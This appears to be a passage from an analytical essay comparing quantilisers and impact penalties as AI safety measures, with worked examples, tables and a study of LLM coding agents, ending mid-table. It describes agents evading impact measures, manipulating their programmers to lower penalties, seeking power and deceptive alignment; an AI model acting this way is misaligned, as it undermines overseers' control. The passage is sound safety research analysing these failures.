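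They themselves suggest using a causal graph of the task. The baseline would stop the agent from undoing whatever follows from reaching the goal, such as the vase staying whole, but leave it free to undo other effects, such as the open door. But harmful effects can also follow from reaching the goal. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent has to paint all cars pink. People noticing their pink cars is a consequence of success, but if the agent used self-replicating nanomachines as paint, so is the nanomachines' later consumption of other matter. A baseline that protects every consequence of success would stop the agent from undoing either effect.

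### Interference

In the sushi game, agents interfered by taking a diner's dish, even though this did not help them reach their goal sooner. They did so because the starting-state baseline would have penalised them once the diner had eaten, since eating is irreversible.

Simple unreachability did not cause interference, but only by accident. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

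The inaction baseline fixes this case but leaves a subtler problem. An agent's work changes how other people behave, and those changes count as the agent's impact, so the agent can lower its penalty by controlling people. Arbital describes an agent that alters its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had never started the task. An agent that works on a series of tasks might also influence its programmers to choose tasks with less impact.

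Designers could avoid this by not penalising the agent for anything people choose to do. But then an agent could escape the penalty by persuading people to do the damage for it. Comparing two states of the world does not settle how much responsibility the agent bears for a person's action.

### Insensitivity to magnitude

A penalty is insensitive to magnitude if it charges about the same for small and large harms. In the box game, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it down leaves it stuck in a corner. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer, but the agent can push it back later. Neither move lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because after pushing the box back it is on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gives both moves the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent takes the shorter route and pushes the box into the corner.

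Relative reachability and AUP both fixed this, because a box in a corner rules out many more states and goals. But relative reachability only reduces the insensitivity. Suppose a room contains 100 vases and, ignoring the robot's position, its state is just which vases are broken. Breaking one vase rules out the half of all states in which it is whole, and breaking another rules out half of what remains. With δ = 1, the penalty is 0.5 for the first vase, 0.25 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth, so an agent that has broken ten vases has almost no reason to spare the other ninety.

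AUP can give the same penalty for breaking each vase if it has one auxiliary goal per vase, but the designers would have to know that the vases matter. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states in relative reachability by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback.

In a chaotic environment, the penalty can be near its maximum for every action. Moving an arm disturbs the air, and the disturbance eventually changes the weather. If the measure counts the position of every air molecule, the agent incurs a near-maximum penalty whatever it does, so it may as well choose the weather that suits it, even a hurricane. Arbital warns that this fault might appear only after training. An agent with a simple model of the world would predict few effects from most of its actions and behave cautiously. A more capable version would realise that everything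 it does affects everything else, and the penalty would then be about the same for all its options.

In the disk-space example, if every plan except doing nothing had an impact of 10, the agent would never compress the logs. It would wipe the disk at any λ below 1 and do nothing at any λ above 1.

Describing the world in broader terms helps, as Armstrong and Levinstein argued, but Lindner and colleagues note that chaotic effects can change even a broad description, for example from sun to rain. They favour another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals, comparing forecasts, because moving an arm barely changes the weather forecast, while deliberately causing a hurricane changes it a lot. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on this.

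A penalty based on forecasts for individual people could also miss widespread harm. An agent that released poison without being able to predict who would be harmed might hardly change the forecast for any one person. Someone would therefore have to choose which totals, such as the number of people poisoned, to add to the forecast.

### Penalising beneficial effects

Impact penalties are based on the assumption that change is usually bad. Lindner and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong with an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions make the same amount of product, but one releases a tonne of toxic waste and the other releases two tonnes of oxygen. The system chooses the toxic reaction, which releases less mass, at every penalty weight λ low enough for the plant to run at all.

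The penalty also discourages unexpected benefits. If the system found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job, the penalty would lower its score for using it.

Penalising only losses would leave some benefits unpenalised, but AUP would then no longer deter the agent from disabling its off switch. Designers can instead choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, such as clean air. This could solve the plant's problem, but designers would again have to write down what matters and might leave something out, which is the difficulty that impact penalties were meant to avoid.

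An easier option is for the system to ask a person before taking an action with a high penalty. It would report that it could remove carbon dioxide, and the person would decide whether it should. This works when the system has time to wait and the person can judge the proposal.

### Evading the measure

The faults so far come from penalties that apply to the wrong things. Evasion happens when a harmful plan has little or no measured impact. An agent that maximises U − λI can find such a plan without trying to deceive anyone, because a plan with high U and low I has a high total.

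In the disk-space example, plan F's measured impact is zero, so its total is 9 at every λ.

| λ | A: do nothing | B: clear temporary files | C: compress logs | D: delete backups | E: wipe disk | F: overwrite other team's files | Plan chosen | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 9 | E | −90 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | F | −91 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −4 | −10 | 9 | F | −91 |
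| 100 | 0 | −96 | −94 | −592 | −990 | 9 | F | −91 |

Wiping the disk has a total of 10 − 10λ, which falls below 9 when λ exceeds 0.1. Above that value, the agent always chooses plan F, which has a true value of −91. The penalty stops the agent from wiping the disk, but the outcome is slightly worse than with no penalty.

Raising λ further cannot help, because plan F's penalty is zero at any λ. Raising it instead widens plan F's lead over the plans the designers would like. Plan F scores 3 + λ more than compressing the logs, so its lead is 5 at λ = 2 and 103 at λ = 100. A hard limit on impact also fails, since plan F satisfies even a limit of zero.

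Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. When designers block a harmful plan, the agent may next choose a similar plan that the block misses. Extending the measure to the other team's server would catch plan F and many other plans that damage that server, so it is a better fix than forbidding plans one at a time. But it would not catch a plan that does its damage somewhere else.

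The risk grows with the number of plans the agent can consider. Suppose one plan in a million scores highly, does great harm and has no measured impact. An agent that compares a hundred plans has a 0.01% chance of encountering one, while an agent that compares ten million will find about ten. Tests on the weaker agent would almost certainly miss the problem.

Adjusting λ automatically does not close the gap either, although it does make λ much easier to choose. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to agents built on language models. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score each available action. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

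new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the average loss the designers will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. Harm raises λ and harmless actions lower it. The long-run average loss is then at most α, however the situations vary. This answers one of Lindner and colleagues' complaints, that designers had no sound way to choose λ.

The guarantee requires the fallback to be harmless and every other action to have a penalty above zero, so that a large enough λ always makes the agent choose the fallback. Plan F violates the second condition, so each time the agent overwrites the other team's files, λ rises and the agent overwrites them again.

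A very small penalty is nearly as bad. If plan F had a measured impact of 0.1, the agent would keep choosing it until λ reached 90. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each harmful run raises λ by 0.285, so if λ started at zero, the agent would do serious harm 316 times before it stopped. It would then do nothing, because compressing the logs is not the best choice at any λ.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software repair tasks. An agent wrote three patches for each task. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of being written under an instruction to insert a security flaw, and the fallback was a minimal patch written without that instruction. Always using the thorough patch solved 29% of tasks but introduced a flaw in 55%. Always using the fallback solved 12% and introduced none. With a target flaw rate of 5%, the method introduced flaws in 5.0% of tasks and solved 14.3%.

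The rate of flaws matched the target closely, but the overseers seem to have added little. Choosing at random between the thorough patch and the fallback, in proportions that gave the same 5.0% rate, would have solved about 13.5% of tasks. With a 25% target, the method solved 19.7%, against about 18.5% for a random choice with the same rate of flaws. So most of the safety came from using the fallback more often, not from recognising the bad patches. One reason may be that an overseer raises a patch's penalty as much by rating it much better than the fallback as by rating it much worse.

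The method did better in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a 15% target, it reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because λ rises only after harm occurs.

### Whether impact can be measured without human values

Much of the appeal of an impact measure is that designers might not have to specify what people value. Alexander Turner, who developed AUP, originally argued that a measure should be value-neutral because it is most useful when attempts to teach an AI system human values have failed. A measure that depended on those attempts would fail too. To recognise bad effects reliably, a measure would have to include most of the values that designers had been unable to specify.

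Arbital presents this aim sympathetically but gives reasons to doubt that it is achievable. Which parts of the world people want left alone depends on complicated facts about people, and the hope is that "have few side effects" is much simpler than "avoid bad effects". For instance, an agent might be allowed only the typical consequences of its task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead to the owner noticing, while very few lead to nanomachines consuming the neighbourhood, so this rule would allow the first effect and forbid the second. But the rule gives the wrong answer for an agent shutting down a nuclear plant, because people would want the agent to prevent any release of radiation even if a typical shutdown released some.

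In the comments on Vika's post, Armstrong argued that an impact measure has to account for what things mean to people, because killing a pedestrian is terrible and making a pigeon fly away is fine. Vika replied that measures such as AUP can distinguish these, since a death removes many more options. Koen Holtman then asked about a vehicle that has to run over one person, several pigeons or several cats. He doubted that counting lost options would reproduce people's views about how these compare.

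Turner answered that impact measures have two purposes. One is to stop a very capable AI system from seizing power, and he expected that any clean solution to this would not need information about human values. The other is to prevent ordinary side effects. He thought AUP could go a long way towards this too, but that a full solution would need information about values. One reason is the comparison between pigeons and cats. Another is that if an agent breaks vases on the other side of the planet, its own ability to achieve goals hardly changes, so AUP does not penalise the damage.

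Plan F is harmful in much the same way, because the agent may never need the other team's files. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general point that AUP protects the agent's own options, not those of the people it affects. It proposes constraining harm to those people first and letting the agent pursue its goal only within that constraint. The constraint covers the right people, but the designers then have to specify who they are and what counts as harming them.

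Turner's division seems right, though his first claim is harder to test than his second. Clearing temporary files and deleting old backups both destroy data permanently. If the temporary files were larger, a measure that counted only lost data would assign more impact to clearing them, even though that plan is harmless. To rank the plans correctly, the measure needs some information about which files people want. Vika agreed that measures probably cannot do without such information entirely, but suggested that an agent could learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world, such as the administrator's habit of keeping backups and clearing temporary files. Holtman replied that a measure built this way still gets its values from people, though less directly.

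Critics also doubt that a value-neutral impact measure can be both safe and useful. If it is strict enough to rule out every catastrophe without reference to what people care about, it may also rule out most valuable work, because that work also changes the world. The gridworld and SafeLife results do not settle this, because those tasks required very little change.

Arbital suggests a more modest use for an imperfect impact measure: listing a plan's largest effects for people to review. People could approve the beneficial effects, but the review would still miss any effects that the measure missed. In a discussion on LessWrong's page *Low impact*, one participant argued that a system trained to predict human judgements could do at least as well without an explicit measure. Another worried that any check strict enough to catch disasters would produce a huge number of false alarms, because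 a limited AI system would not know enough to tell the difference.

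## Whether the two methods cover each other's weaknesses

A quantiliser and an impact penalty go wrong on different plans in the disk-space example, which suggests that an agent with both would be safer than an agent with either. The argument for this has five premises:

1. A quantiliser does harm through negligence when harmful actions are common in its base distribution γ.
2. An impact penalty discourages those actions, provided that it measures them.
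3. An agent that maximises a penalised score exploits flaws in the penalty.
4. Quantilising limits how often the agent can exploit them.
5. The two methods seldom fail on the same action.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes a similar case using an AI system whose task is to paint one car pink. An agent with only an impact penalty would search through strange plans to reduce its impact at the twentieth decimal place, and that search would tend to break a measure with even a subtle flaw. An agent with only mild optimisation might find a low-effort plan that still turned whole galaxies into pink cars. An agent with both properties and a small, achievable goal seems more likely to paint the car and stop. Arbital advises making each part as sound as possible, then assuming that it has a flaw anyway and designing the rest of the system to cope with it.

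### Three harmful plans

Plans D, E and F test the first four premises. In this table the penalised maximiser uses λ = 2, and the quantiliser ranks plans by U alone.

| Plan | Probability under γ | Measured impact | Penalised maximiser chooses it | 0.1-quantiliser chooses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D: delete old backups | 8% | 6 | Never | 80% |
| E: wipe the disk | 1% | 10 | Never | 10% |
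| F: overwrite another team's files | 1% | 0 | Always | 10% |

Plan D illustrates negligence. The administrator deletes old backups fairly often, and nothing in the quantiliser's procedure steers it away from a harmful habit that scores well. The penalty easily prevents this, since a penalised maximiser prefers compressing the logs to deleting the backups at any λ above 0.4.

The seriousness of negligence depends on γ. In the SABENCH tests, language-model agents took unauthorised actions in 15.2% of runs. If designers used such an agent as γ, the guaranteed upper bound for a 0.1-quantiliser would be ten times that rate, or 152% of runs, so the guarantee would not limit unauthorised actions.

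Both methods restrain plan E, but only quantilising restrains plan F. Quantilising caps an action's probability at γ(a)/q, whatever score the agent uses to rank its plans. So a 0.1-quantiliser chooses plan F at most one time in ten, even if it ranks plans by the penalised score that makes a maximiser choose F every time.

That protection depends on the total probability of the harmful plans that the measure misses. The penalty moves these plans up the ranking because it lowers the scores of useful plans but not theirs. If their total probability under γ is at least q, the quantiliser may choose only these plans. In the example the total is 1%, so at q = 0.01 a quantiliser that ranks by the penalised score (again with λ = 2) always overwrites the other team's files. Quantilising limits exploitation of the measure's gaps only if the probability that people hit the same gaps by accident is much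 lower than q.

### The case for preferring mild optimisation

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, pointed out both weaknesses in 2019 but still preferred mild optimisation to impact measures. He was considering both as backups in case nobody finds a way to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

His first complaint applies to both methods. An impact penalty gives people a slider from "safety" to "capability", and somebody then has to persuade them to keep it near the safe end. He would prefer a theory that gave the best setting or, better still, a method in which performing well and doing what people meant were the same thing. He acknowledged that these might be unattainable, in which case a backup would still be worth having.

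A quantiliser's q is also a slider, but Demski thought that a theory of the best setting was more likely to yield a mild optimiser than an impact measure. This view has some support. Designers who know a limit on γ's average hidden cost can calculate the best q before the agent acts. Overman and Bayati's automatic adjustment, the nearest equivalent for λ, raises λ only after harm has occurred.

Demski's main objection is that an impact measure still lets the agent optimise hard for something that isn't quite what people want. Because of the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, he thought even a measure with no known flaw gave reason to worry. A perfect penalty would improve a bad goal and make a good one only slightly worse. But a slightly wrong penalty can make a goal worse than having no penalty, and he thought a safety measure should not carry that risk. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical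 plant example, the system prefers the toxic reaction only because of the penalty.

Quantilising can also make things worse. Suppose the disk holds only scratch files, so wiping it does no harm. The maximiser then wipes it and achieves a true value of 10, while a 0.1-quantiliser still puts 90% of its probability on plans D and F and achieves −9.7. A quantiliser can therefore do worse than the maximiser it replaces, but its expected hidden cost is limited, here to at most ten times the administrator's. A faulty penalty sets no such limit, so Demski's point survives in a weaker form.

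Demski conceded that a mild optimiser could cause a catastrophe through negligence, where a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid one, but he considered negligence the more acceptable and more tractable problem. This seems right when the base distribution γ comes from careful people doing familiar work, because designers can watch them and estimate the harm. It is less convincing when γ comes from a language model that often exceeds its authority. Demski also pointed out that neither method settles how to get a system to do what people want. It is hard to be confident that either avoids badly violating people's preferences while nobody properly understands what a preference is.

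A blunter objection, raised in the discussion of Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), is that over-optimising a flawed goal is the underlying problem and high impact is a particularly bad symptom of it. On this view, soft optimisation addresses the problem directly, whereas an impact measure only adds one more important item to the goal.

This fits the wiped disk, but not the vase on the robot's shortest path or the deleted backups. People delete backups without optimising very hard, so weaker optimisation would not prevent the harm.

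Defenders of impact measures reply that critics often fault the measures for failing at jobs nobody intended them to do. A penalty could be a temporary precaution for a system that is still learning what people value. The system might start with laundry and dishes, and take on more consequential work as it learns more. Designers could also use a penalty only during training and testing, when a half-trained model might do something drastic, or use it to stop a question-answering system from influencing the world except through its answers. Even an impact measure that nobody deploys could help researchers separate concepts they now confuse.

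Most of these aims are more modest than restraining a powerful maximiser indefinitely, so an imperfect measure might be good enough for them. But the measure still has to work for a while, and a training run is long enough for an agent to find a gap in it. The same defence also includes the concession that a low-impact system might be unable to compete with systems that have no penalty.

### Whether quantilisers seek power

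An agent seeks power, in the sense used here, when it keeps its options open by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that many kinds of agent tend to seek power for most of the goals they could have. The result applies even to some mild optimisers, namely quantilisers with a particular kind of γ.

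Their result concerns retargetability, the ability of designers to redirect an agent's choices by changing its goal. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where the player's character can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and then reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser chooses death in two of these arrangements and survival in the other four. Whenever an arrangement favours death, swapping death's utility with that of either fruit makes it favour survival.

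The general theorem works in the same way. Suppose each rearrangement of a goal that makes the agent prefer a small set of outcomes can be matched with n others that make it prefer a larger set, with no rearrangement counted twice. Then the agent prefers the larger set under at least n times as many rearrangements as it prefers the smaller one. An agent with more power can reach more outcomes, so the larger set usually consists of outcomes that require power.

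For quantilisers, Turner and Tadepalli assume that γ is uniform, so that every outcome the agent could bring about has the same probability. The larger set must also contain n copies of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling the outcomes turns the smaller set into n different parts of the larger. The proof then holds for every q. Applied to the three Pac-Man outcomes, it gives these results:

| q | Arrangements favouring survival | Arrangements with equal chances | Arrangements favouring death | Average probability of survival |
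| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 (same as maximising) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 (no optimisation) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Whatever the value of q, the average equals the share of outcomes that involve survival, because averaging over all the arrangements treats every outcome alike. If outcomes that required seizing resources outnumbered the rest by a thousand to one, the agent would seize resources about 99.9% of the time on average, however mild it was.

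This depends on γ being uniform over outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. An agent that chose each small movement at random would rarely achieve anything, but one that chose a random outcome and competently brought it about would often need to gain power first.

The theorem does not apply when γ is modelled on human behaviour, because the agent's choice depends on how often people take an action as well as on the action's utility. If people seize resources with probability much lower than q, the quantiliser will seldom do so, whatever its goal.

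Designers could lose this protection by discarding plans that achieve nothing. Suppose 99.9% of the plans drawn from γ achieve nothing, 0.09% do something useful and safe, and 0.01% seize resources. Removing the plans that achieve nothing before quantilising raises the share that seize resources from 0.01% to 10%, so a 0.1-quantiliser can then seize resources every time. Designers therefore need to know how safe γ is among the plans that achieve something.

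The theorem establishes that choosing less strictly among outcomes doesn't by itself protect against power-seeking, and that all the protection comes from γ. It doesn't give the probability that a real system will seek power, because it counts rearrangements of a goal, and designers don't choose among those at random. It also requires a symmetry between outcomes that real environments may only approximate.

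Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is another answer, because it penalises gains in ability. Suppose that one outcome requires no extra power and two outcomes do, and that their utilities are again 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser seeks power in four of the six possible orders. With a penalty of 6 on each outcome that requires power, it does so in only two, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early proposal for AUP, claimed that the method seemed to go a long way towards neutralising an agent's drives to protect itself and acquire resources.

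But the penalty helps only if it measures the gain in power. The same proposal quotes a demanding standard for any impact measure inside an advanced agent, that no clever strategy should be able to evade it. If the agent finds a way to gain power without changing its measured ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, its penalty is zero and it again seeks power in four arrangements out of six. Turner was more cautious in his later dissertation, where he offered AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and acknowledged that he had no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

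The two methods seem complementary here. A γ modelled on people protects better against drastic seizures of power, because people almost never attempt them. AUP could help with milder power-seeking. People routinely ask for more access or money than a job needs, so a quantiliser would often do the same, and AUP's penalty on gains in ability would discourage it.

### When both methods fail together

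The premise that the two methods seldom fail on the same action is the weakest of the five. It holds in the original disk-space example. Deleting the backups is common, but the impact measure covers it. The measure misses overwriting the other team's files, but that action is rare, so quantilisation is unlikely to select it. Neither method guards against a harmful plan that is common and that the impact measure misses.

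Suppose the backups in the example sit on a separate machine, as backups often do. A measure that covers only the agent's own server then gives plan D an impact of zero instead of 6, and a 0.1-quantiliser deletes the backups 80% of the time, whether or not its score includes the penalty.

Correlation between failures quickly erodes the benefit of a second safeguard. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails with probability p, that harm occurs only if both fail, and that ρ is the correlation between their failures. The probability that both fail is

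p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation ρ | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint failure rate for the less reliable pair and multiplies it by eleven for the more reliable pair. Ignoring correlation therefore causes the largest proportional errors in estimates of catastrophic risk, where people hope to multiply several small probabilities.

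Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Much weaker correlation can still make joint failure far more likely than it would be under independence. If a single shared fault disables all ten safeguards 1% of the time, their joint failure rate is at least 1%, which is a hundred million times the rate for independent failures.

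There are good reasons to expect quantilisation and impact penalties to share some faults. One reason is that both depend on people noticing harm. When people notice that a habit does harm, they tend to stop, which makes the habit rarer in γ, and designers are more likely to include the harm in the impact measure. If nobody notices the harm, the habit stays common in γ and the impact measure omits the harm.

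Both methods may also rely on the same predictions. Arbital describes an impact penalty as the expected distance between the outcome of the agent's policy and the outcome of doing nothing. Its account of quantilising also has the agent estimate outcomes relative to doing nothing. If the agent's model of the world is wrong, or the designers choose a poor definition of doing nothing, both methods can fail at once.

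Bad predictions make the quantiliser's ranking less reliable but don't affect its ceiling on harm, which depends only on how often γ takes each action. This protection fails if the model that makes these predictions also supplies γ. For example, a language model could predict both what administrators do and what happens afterwards. If its training data contained little about the backup machine, it might overestimate how often administrators delete backups and also predict that deleting them has little effect.

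The two methods can also obstruct the same good outcomes. According to Arbital, if a good long-term future is very improbable given the way things are now, a quantiliser would try to fall short of it. An impact measure could penalise the same future because reaching it would change a great deal. Combining the methods doesn't help, since each gives the agent a reason to settle for less.

Dung and Mai rated seven alignment techniques against seven general conditions under which a technique might fail. The techniques did not include quantilisation or impact penalties, and Dung and Mai based the ratings on theoretical argument, which they call exploratory. They concluded that RLHF and two other methods built on the standard training pipeline share almost all their failure modes, but that AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a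 model's internal activity, fail under largely different conditions.

Two of the conditions on their list would plausibly defeat both quantilisation and impact penalties. One is unwillingness to accept a "safety tax", the loss of performance that safety requires. A quantiliser with a large q and a regulariser with a large λ both give up proxy utility, so a company under competitive pressure has the same reason to lower both values. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a trained system only pretends to share its designers' aims. Both methods assume that the system ranks and selects its actions as the designers specified.

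Designers can reduce the more ordinary shared faults, for instance by taking γ from administrators' records and building the impact measure from a different source, such as complaints from other teams. They could then replay past incidents to see whether the two methods miss the same ones. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a safeguard with unusual failures over a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. Suppose a quantiliser fails 10% of the time. Adding an impact measure that independently fails 20% of the time lowers the joint failure rate to 2%, whereas one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the quantiliser also fails, lowers it to 5%.

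## Ways to combine the methods and what each guarantees

Designers can add an impact measure I to a quantiliser at several points, and the point they choose determines which guarantee survives. Five constructions cover the main options:

1. Penalised ranking: rank the plans by U − λI instead of U, then quantilise.
2. Impact filter: discard every plan whose impact exceeds a limit, then quantilise the rest by U.
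3. Reweighted base: multiply each plan's probability under γ by exp(−βI), rescale, then quantilise by U.
4. Impact-only base: ignore human behaviour, build the base distribution from the impact measure alone, then quantilise by U.
5. Least-impact choice: take the top fraction q by U and always choose the plan with the least impact in it.

The calculations below apply them to the six plans for freeing disk space, with q = 0.2, λ = 1, β = 0.5 and an impact limit of 1. A 0.2-quantiliser that ranks by U alone has a true value of −6.85.

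### Penalised ranking

The ceiling on expected hidden cost stays the same, because Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q holds for any ranking. Even if the designers ranked the plans by a faulty formula, expected hidden cost would be at most its value under γ divided by q, which is 2.8/0.2 = 14 here.

With λ = 1, plan F (overwrite another team's files) comes first with a penalised score of 9, and plan C (compress old logs) comes second with 5. F fills 0.01 of the 0.2 available and C fills the rest, so the agent chooses F 5% of the time and C 95% of the time. On average, its U is 6.15, its hidden cost is 5 and its true value is 1.15. A maximiser with the same penalised score always chooses F, which gives a true value of −91.

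Any λ between 0.44 and 6 gives the same policy, so λ doesn't have to be chosen carefully. Above 6, the agent does nothing 95% of the time but still chooses F the other 5%, which gives a true value of −4.55.

The penalty also has a limited price. Let Q₀ be the quantiliser that ranks by U, and Q₁ the one that ranks by U − λI. No policy within the caps γ(a)/q has a higher average U − λI than Q₁, so

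E_Q₀[U] − E_Q₁[U] ≤ λ(E_Q₀[I] − E_Q₁[I]).

The left side cannot be negative, because no policy within the caps has a higher average U than Q₀. So adding the penalty never raises average measured impact, and it lowers average U by at most λ for each unit of impact it removes. In the example, average impact falls from 3.4 to 0.95 and average U from 7.15 to 6.15.

However, the penalty cannot improve the worst case, because quantilising by U already gives the best trade-offs between U and guaranteed cost, as *when to use quantilization* explains. If the designers know only that hidden cost averages at most 2.8 under γ, ranking by U guarantees a true value of 7.15 − 14 = −6.85, while the penalised ranking guarantees only 6.15 − 14 = −7.85. The penalty therefore lowers the guarantee by 1 point, though it improves the actual result by 8. The reason to add it is a belief that actions with higher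 measured impact tend to have higher hidden cost, which the guarantee doesn't depend on.

### Impact filter

A limit of 1 removes plans D and E (delete old backups and wipe the disk). The remaining plans have a total probability under γ of p = 0.91. Rescaling divides each plan's probability by p, and quantilising can divide it by q as well, so

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/(pq).

The density ratio can now reach 5.49 instead of 5, which raises the ceiling on hidden cost from 14 to 15.4. The agent chooses F 5.5% of the time and C otherwise, which gives a true value of 0.67.

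Designers can restore the original ceiling by keeping the top q/p of the filtered list, or 22%, instead of the top 20%. In this example, that gives exactly the same policy as the penalised ranking. Unlike the ranking, the filter also guarantees that the agent never takes a plan with a measured impact above the limit. Only harm from the remaining plans then counts towards the ceiling. Those plans contribute 1.0 to γ's average hidden cost of 2.8, so a designer who knew this could lower the ceiling to 5.5.

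A stricter limit can be less safe. A limit of zero removes the useful plans and leaves only plan A (do nothing) and plan F, the one harmful plan that the measure misses. p falls to 0.31, the agent overwrites the other team's files 16% of the time, and its true value falls to −14.7.

*Low impact agency* (2023) suggests another filter, which rules out plans off the efficient frontier of value and impact. A plan is off the frontier if some other plan scores at least as well with no more impact, and is strictly better on one of the two. Plan F scores 9 with no measured impact, so this rule removes A, B, C and D. The agent then quantilises between F and E and always wipes the disk. Correcting F's impact to 10 helps little. The rule then removes B (clear temporary files) and F, which leaves p at 0.59 and the true value at −7.56. B is harmless and makes up 40% of the administrator's behaviour, so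 removing it increases the harmful plans' share of what remains.

Jessica Taylor's "targeted-impact" quantilisation, as MIRI described it when announcing her paper, would have designers specify a restricted domain in which the quantiliser must have low impact, without requiring low impact overall. The hope was to get a disproportionately large share of the benefits of maximisation relative to the drawbacks.

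In the disk-space example, a simple way to apply this is to discard the plans that disturb a protected domain. Protecting only the other team's server removes F and gives a true value of −2.08. Protecting only the backups removes D and E and gives 0.67. Protecting both leaves the agent compressing the logs every time, for a true value of 6. This works very well if the designers know which domains to protect, but a list of protected domains can omit something, just as a list of forbidden plans can.

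### Putting impact into the base distribution

The reweighted base makes high-impact plans rarer without ruling them out. The new probability of a plan is

γ′(a) = γ(a)exp(−βI(a))/Z,

where Z is the average of exp(−βI) under γ. Quantilising γ′ then gives

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)exp(−βI(a))/(Zq).

This ceiling differs from plan to plan. In the example Z is 0.678, so the density ratio can be at most 7.37 for a plan with zero measured impact and at most 0.05 for wiping the disk. The agent therefore wipes the disk at most once in 2,000 times, compared with once in 20 for an ordinary 0.2-quantiliser. Compared with that quantiliser, the ceiling is lower for plans with a measured impact above 0.78 and higher for plans below it, including F.

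If the designers don't know where hidden costs come from, they have to use the highest ratio, which raises the upper bound on expected hidden cost from 14 to 20.7. The agent chooses F 7.4% of the time and C 89% of the time, for a true value of −1.44. The reweighting removes most of the harm from D and E but makes the agent choose F more often.

Designers can again restore the original ceiling by raising the fraction they keep, this time to q/Z, or 29%. True value rises to 0.31, still below the 1.15 that the penalised ranking gives for the same ceiling. One reason is that compressing the logs has some measured impact, so the reweighting makes that useful plan less common relative to doing nothing.

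The impact-only base does not use γ. It gives each action a probability that depends on the action's attainable utility penalty. A commenter suggested this in a 2019 online discussion of where base distributions come from, after someone objected that a very good model of a person predicts a single action. The method might produce a mild optimiser that is explicitly low-impact and needs no complicated model of humans.

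Suppose the base distribution gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−βI), regardless of how often the administrator chooses it. F and A have no measured impact, so each gets 31%. F is near the top of the ranking by U, so a 0.2-quantiliser with this base overwrites the other team's files 99% of the time and wipes the disk the other 1%, for a true value of about −91.

The quantiliser's inequality still holds, but only relative to the new base distribution, whose average hidden cost is already 31. Nothing limits how much more often the agent takes an action than people do. The probabilities also depend on how the designers write the list, since ten slightly different versions of F would each get a share, whereas a human base distribution would divide F's 1% among them.

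Another participant asked what advantage the proposal had over ordinary reinforcement learning on U with an attainable utility penalty. The proposer answered that it would also be mild inside the algorithm, which might avoid problems with inner optimisers, which are search processes that arise within a trained system and have their own goals. The proposer said they had not thought much further about how the agent would behave. A penalised maximiser also chooses F in the disk-space example, so the proposal has no clear advantage there. If the measure gave F an impact of 10, the maximiser would compress the logs every time and achieve 6, while the impact-only base would achieve 2.27.

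### Least-impact choice

Choosing the least-impact plan from the top fifth by U can select a harmful plan every time, although it seems like the most cautious way to combine the methods because every plan in that fifth scores well. Here the top fifth contains E, F, D and half of C's probability. F has the least measured impact of these, so the agent always chooses F, which overwrites the other team's files and has a true value of −91.

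The ceiling is lost because the last step is a maximisation. The agent takes F 100 times as often as the administrator does, and would take it a million times as often if the administrator's probability of taking F were one in a million. The quantiliser reduced the list to a few high-scoring plans, and the agent then picked the one with the lowest reading on an imperfect measure. Taylor and colleagues describe how minimising such a measure could go wrong in a more capable system, which might use every resource it has to stop bystanders noticing it during its daily tasks.

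Making the last step random does not fully fix the problem. Suppose the agent keeps the quantiliser's probabilities for the top fifth and multiplies them by exp(−βI). It then chooses F 13% of the time, and its true value is −7.50, slightly worse than ranking by U alone. Reweighting before the cut gave −1.44 because some of the probability taken from D and E went to harmless plans outside the top fifth, whereas after the cut it can go only to C and F.

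### The five constructions compared

The table's last column shows what would happen if the impact measure also covered the other team's server and gave F an impact of 10.

| Construction | Average U | Hidden cost | Ceiling on hidden cost | True value | True value if the measure covers F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
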